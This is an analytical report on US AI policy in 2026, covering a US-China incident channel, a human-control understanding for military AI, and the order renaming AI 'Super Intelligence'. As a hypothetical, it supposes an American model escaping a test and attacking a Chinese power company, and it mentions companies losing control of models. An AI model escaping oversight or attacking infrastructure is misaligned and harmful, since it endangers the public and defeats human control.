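Trump had also begun to discuss AI risks with China. After he met Xi Jinping at the White House in late September, his administration announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel through which each government can contact the other about a serious incident. Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

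A channel like this would be useful if, for example, an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might take that for a deliberate attack by the US government, and a quick call could stop them from retaliating. However, Berkowitz writes that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A government might also hesitate to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model, just as the companies had hesitated.

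The channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Exchanges about testing models before release could prevent some of these incidents, but the agreement Berkowitz describes doesn't include such exchanges. They would be harder to arrange because a government that shared its test results would show its main rival what its own models could do and where they were weak. Sharing methods is easier. Each side could explain how it tests whether a model can copy itself to another computer, for instance, without revealing any model's results. But some methods may be risky to share, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information.

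The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The same week, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, this wasn't in any written statement released after the talks. The claim therefore rests on the word of Bessent, who had helped run the negotiations and had an interest in showing results. He may well be right, but without a published text, each government can later describe the agreement in whatever way suits it.

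Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that one in its written account of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more, which makes it vaguer. For example, an officer who has an hour to approve 100 targets chosen by software is involved in every decision, but has only 36 seconds for each.

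Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy can. He agreed with the two presidents that governments need to specify which decisions must stay in human hands, since commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But he thought researchers still hadn't worked out specifically how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Without concrete examples, it is hard to write rules to prevent that.

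The Shenzhen understanding doesn't depend on AGI, because military commanders were already using AI to choose targets. The incident channel is meant for a future problem, since no escaped model was publicly known to have caused a crisis between the two countries. But accidents only somewhat worse than those of the summer would be enough to make it necessary.

### "I don't mind guardrails"

In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trump sounded more flexible. When CBS asked whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable and added, "I don't mind guardrails". He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards but didn't want regulations that would leave the United States in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

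He added that China "has no guardrails", which is wrong. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public, although its officials are mostly concerned with political content. These rules may do little to prevent a loss of control of AI, but they show that a country can make its companies wait for approval and still compete.

The two halves of Trump's answer are consistent, since he could accept any rule that let America keep its lead. How much regulation that allows depends on what the rules delay. A 30-day review before release holds up sales, but the company's researchers can keep working on the next model. A pause in training would threaten the lead much more. On this view, Trump could accept compulsory tests, incident reports and audits without giving up the lead, and would still refuse what Amodei had asked for in September.

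But he hadn't proposed any of those rules. Later that month, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said, "We have to be careful. We have to cherish it." The tone was warmer than "hoax", but not much can be inferred from it, because he had just lost an election in which voters of both parties were worried about AI. He would also need Democratic votes for any AI law, including one to override the states.

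### Did safety come back under another name?

The events of 2026 can be read as the administration rediscovering the dangers that had worried Biden's officials and calling them "security" and "control", or as it keeping its 2025 policy and adding voluntary promises. The table compares the main measures with Biden's.

| Aim | Biden | Trump in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what new models can do | Compulsory reports of safety tests, and voluntary government tests | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release, and voluntary tests |
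| Learn about accidents | No general duty on developers to report them | A reporting system under construction |
| Have someone else check the companies | The AI Safety Institute | CAISI, and the outside auditors in the accord |
| Keep powerful models from rivals | Licences to export the most advanced weights | The June letter to Anthropic |
| Stop a dangerous release | No explicit power in the 2023 order | No explicit power, but the letter had much the same effect |

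The aims are very similar. Trump's officials wanted to know more about accidents than Biden's had asked for, and they very bluntly warned companies that failed to report. So the first reading is right that the administration had come to take several of the old dangers seriously.

The second reading better describes how the administration pursued those aims. In June Trump ruled out licences, in September he signed a non-binding accord, and in October he set up a Force that discussed no new rules. His Justice Department kept challenging state laws. A company that released a dangerous model in December 2026 without telling the government would probably break no federal AI law, just as in December 2025.

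The June letter doesn't fit either reading well. It was compulsory, and it interfered with a private company's product more directly than anything Biden did. But Lutnick improvised it under a law written for exports and eased its terms within two weeks. The letter shows that officials would compel a company to act when a model frightened them enough. It also shows the harm of having no proper procedure. A law that let the government delay a release for stated reasons, with a right of appeal, would have disrupted Anthropic's customers less than a secret letter did.

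On balance, the administration became concerned about AI safety again but did not set up a system of rules. It still disliked regulation after changing its mind about the danger, which suggests that its dislike never depended on thinking AI was harmless.

Officials also tended to act after something had gone wrong. Mythos led to the June order, a jailbreak led to the letter, and the summer's break-ins led to the demand for prompt reports. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI stopped improving. The main exception is early access, which is worth having only if new models are likely to be more dangerous than those already on sale. Justifying it therefore requires a forecast, but only about one release ahead.

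## Does the federal term "Super Intelligence" mean the government expects it?

The term probably doesn't mean that the government expects superintelligence. Trump's September 2026 order gave "Super Intelligence" the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", so an agency can say it uses Super Intelligence without adopting any new technology. The order praises the speed of progress in AI but doesn't predict machines that outperform people.

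### What Executive Order 14434 requires

Trump proposed the name at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

As far as the law allows, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else they write that isn't a statute. They don't have to rewrite existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that the order changes no statute, puts no duties on private companies and sets no penalty.

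Trump also declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Taken literally, that would let an official ignore a grant application because it mentions AI. Arnold & Porter advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, but says they may still want to use the old terms when citing existing laws and contracts.

The order, which Hindustan Times reprinted in full, credits American scientists with naming the field 70 years ago but argues that the technology has outgrown their name. It says that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, that they "increasingly amplify human ingenuity", and that as they improve, they represent "a new era of Super Intelligence".

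This is mostly a claim about the present, though it also describes a trend. The order gives no date, doesn't mention AGI, and doesn't compare AI's abilities with a person's. "Amplify" suggests a tool that makes people more capable, which is close to what Vance promised workers in Paris. Someone who expected machines to surpass people at nearly everything would have had to explain which human abilities would still be worth amplifying.

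### A definition still to come

For now, the order uses the definition in existing federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A program that learns to filter spam would probably qualify.

Because the federal definition refers to objectives set by people, it might not cover a machine that chose its own goals, even if the machine was superintelligent in the technical sense. A lawyer could argue that the machine would still be covered, because somebody must have given it an objective to begin with.

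Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a better definition for Congress to enact. Kratsios had to make the proposal reflect the capabilities the order describes, assess whether to modify or replace the existing definition of AI, and suggest changes to other laws that use the old term. No proposal appears to have been public by early December, though the order didn't require Kratsios to publish one.

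Kratsios had a difficult job because the order uses the term in two ways. Its opening section is about the best systems of 2026, while its interim definition includes much simpler software, such as spam filters. If he followed the opening section, the definition would no longer cover spam filters, and laws that rely on it might not either. If he kept the existing scope, Congress would be applying the term "Super Intelligence" to some very ordinary programs.

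Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government* reports that the White House also wanted the definition to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier". That would be awkward in a statute, because a system might count as Super Intelligence when an agency bought it but not a year later. Congress could avoid this by setting a fixed threshold, but then the definition wouldn't keep up with the frontier as the White House wanted.

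Any new definition also needs votes in Congress. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They have little reason to spend time on Trump's terminology, so the interim definition will probably last for a while.

### How agencies applied it

The Navy's instructions cover operation orders, wargame documents and reports to Congress as well as letters and websites, according to *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026). Senior commanders had 30 days to check their public releases, internal sites and presentations, and then had to report that they had done so. Existing laws keep their wording until Congress amends them.

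The Navy justified the change by claiming that modern systems "now surpass traditional definitions of automation and artificial intelligence". But Black Engineer's *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* shows that the same directive defines Super Intelligence by quoting the traditional definition, so the claim had no effect on which systems the directive covers.

Civilian agencies were less enthusiastic. The National Science Foundation and NIST posted notices saying they were updating their communications to use the term "as directed". The National Institutes of Health told readers that they might see both terms during the transition. None of these notices suggests that staff had reassessed what AI could do.

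The White House applied the term to America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services in plain language. MeriTalk reports that the site runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and that officials planned to add passport renewals and Medicare enrolment. The site may be useful, but renewing a passport does not require superintelligence.

New bodies such as the Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department's task force had the term in their names from the start. Under the order, even a group studying simple AI such as spam filters would have had a similar name.

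### One sentence, three readings

Black Engineer reports that the Department of Homeland Security has said the Coast Guard uses "SI capabilities" to support its eleven missions. That statement could be read in either of the order's two senses of "SI" or in the technical one.

| Sense of "SI" | What the Coast Guard would have | Could it be true in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim federal definition | Any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as a program that estimates where a lifeboat will drift | Easily |
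| The order's opening section | One of the latest frontier models, perhaps to draft reports or search records | Yes |
| Technical | A system far better than people at nearly everything, from navigation to maritime law | Only if somebody had built one in secret |

The ambiguity matters more when a sentence has a date in it. Suppose an agency writes, "We will adopt SI in every office by 2028." In the federal sense, this is a plan to buy software, which the agency could carry out even if AI never improved again. A reader who didn't know about the order could easily mistake it for a forecast that superintelligence, in the technical sense, will exist by 2028 and that the government will be able to buy it.

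Two members of Congress were using the technical sense at almost the same time. Sanders introduced his bill to ban "artificial superintelligence" on 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech, and Casar introduced the House version a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the proposed ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity.

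This would not confuse a court, because the ban has its own definition, but it might confuse voters. Anyone who has learned from federal websites that Super Intelligence answers questions about passports could reasonably think Sanders wants to ban that service. Opponents of the bills could use that confusion, though there is no sign that Trump chose the name for that reason.

The bills would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If they passed, officials would have to use that name because the order doesn't override statutes, but they would still call the department's subject Super Intelligence.

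### Why rename it?

The name could be a piece of marketing, a sincere description of current AI, or a hint that officials expect something much more powerful.

Plenty of evidence suggests the term is marketing. Reporters, including Walker (2026) in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, called the change a rebrand from the first day. Hindustan Times attributed it to a public backlash over electricity prices and jobs. Simkins lists other things Trump has renamed, such as the Gulf of America and Lake America (formerly Lake Ontario).

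Trump seems to have chosen the name "Super Intelligence" to win AI more respect rather than to calm people down. He told reporters that artificial intelligence "is like fake news", apparently meaning that the word "artificial" made a real achievement sound phoney. The new name was less likely to help with people who feared AI or disliked their electricity bills. Many were worried that AI was becoming too powerful, and the name makes it sound more powerful still. In an NBC exit poll five weeks after the order, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

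Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" also predates the alarming models of 2026. When he launched the Action Plan in July 2025, he said that he didn't like anything artificial and that the name should change. Less than three weeks later, Sacks, one of his main AI advisers, was publicly calling AGI overhyped, so it is hard to treat the eventual name change as a sign that the forecast had moved.

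Trump may well have also meant the name as a sincere description of current systems. "It's not artificial," he said on the day he signed the order. "It's very powerful." According to the White House fact sheet, the name conveys the "true capabilities" of the technologies being developed today. People often admire what they sell, so the name could be both sincere and a form of marketing.

"Super Intelligence" is a poor description, though. In *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that some experts call the name more aspirational than accurate. It might suit the best frontier models if "super" just means "very impressive", but it can't suit the simpler software that the interim definition also covers. A name chosen for accuracy would presumably have left that software out.

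Only a few phrases suggest that the government expects superintelligence. The order mentions the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of AI, and Trump said that people were calling it bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Both could reflect a belief that superintelligence is coming, or ordinary excitement about a growing industry. The order sets a deadline for a definition but doesn't require anyone to prepare for superintelligence.

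A better argument against the forecast is that officials who expected real superintelligence within a few years would need a word for it, to tell agencies to watch for it and to write contracts and treaties about it. Trump gave the obvious word to software the government already had. He may not have known the technical meaning, but Kratsios surely did. Kratsios used the new name at the UN Security Council the day after Trump proposed it, and showed no public concern about losing the old meaning.

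So the name is mostly marketing, with a good deal of sincere enthusiasm behind it. Neither requires Trump to have a view on when AI will surpass people.

### Pressure on everyone else

Trump soon went further than his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" On 28 November, the day Kratsios's proposal was due, he criticised the Fox News host Shannon Bream for using the old term. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes Trump's claim that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "Super Intelligence".

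The SEC regulates what public companies tell investors, so it has no obvious power over Bream. It could press companies to change the term in their filings by issuing staff guidance or questioning those that kept the old one. A binding rule would be harder. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC would probably have to weigh the costs and benefits first, and might then face a lawsuit claiming that the rule compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

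The SEC's best legal argument would be that it can define terms to stop companies from misleading investors. But a company that called its spam filter Super Intelligence would surely mislead more investors than one that called it AI.

The industry's response was unclear. Elon Musk corrected himself at a White House event, changing "AI" to "SI". Executives who want contracts or export licences have a reason to adopt the term, so their use of it will be no better evidence of what they expect than an agency's use of it.

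### Counting words after September 2026

Before the order, counting words was a crude but usable way to look for official interest in superintelligence. The Action Plan, for instance, never uses the word, although nothing prevented its use. If officials reissued the plan in 2027 with only the required substitution, a historian who searched it for "super intelligence" would find the term on nearly every page and might conclude that in two years the government had come to expect superintelligence.

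The historian could search only for "superintelligence" as one word, without capitals. That would help with carefully written documents, but many search tools ignore capitals. Listeners can't hear capitals or the space between the words, so anyone transcribing a speech has to guess which sense the speaker meant. The abbreviation "SI" is also ambiguous, because it is the usual short form for the International System of Units, which NIST is responsible for explaining to Americans.

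Counts of the old term would mislead in the opposite direction, making it look as though officials had lost interest in the subject. "Artificial intelligence" should become much rarer in new federal documents, and many of the remaining uses will come from citations of older laws. Even "artificial general intelligence" may become less common, although the order doesn't mention it, because a cautious official who has read the president's post about the enemy might avoid any term containing "artificial".

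Congress and the courts don't have to follow the order, so their documents are a useful comparison. If "superintelligence" also became more common in committee reports and judgments, the order couldn't be the whole explanation. But legislators react to what the president says, and some will use his term to win his favor or provoke him.

It would be safer to look for phrases that the order does not change, such as "loss of control" and "recursive self-improvement", and to check whether officials attach dates or funding to them. The Pentagon's committee on AGI is due to report to Congress on 31 January 2027, which will be an early chance to check. Its members can use the term "artificial general intelligence" because the law that created the committee does. If they discuss what might come after AGI, they will have to explain which kind of superintelligence they mean.
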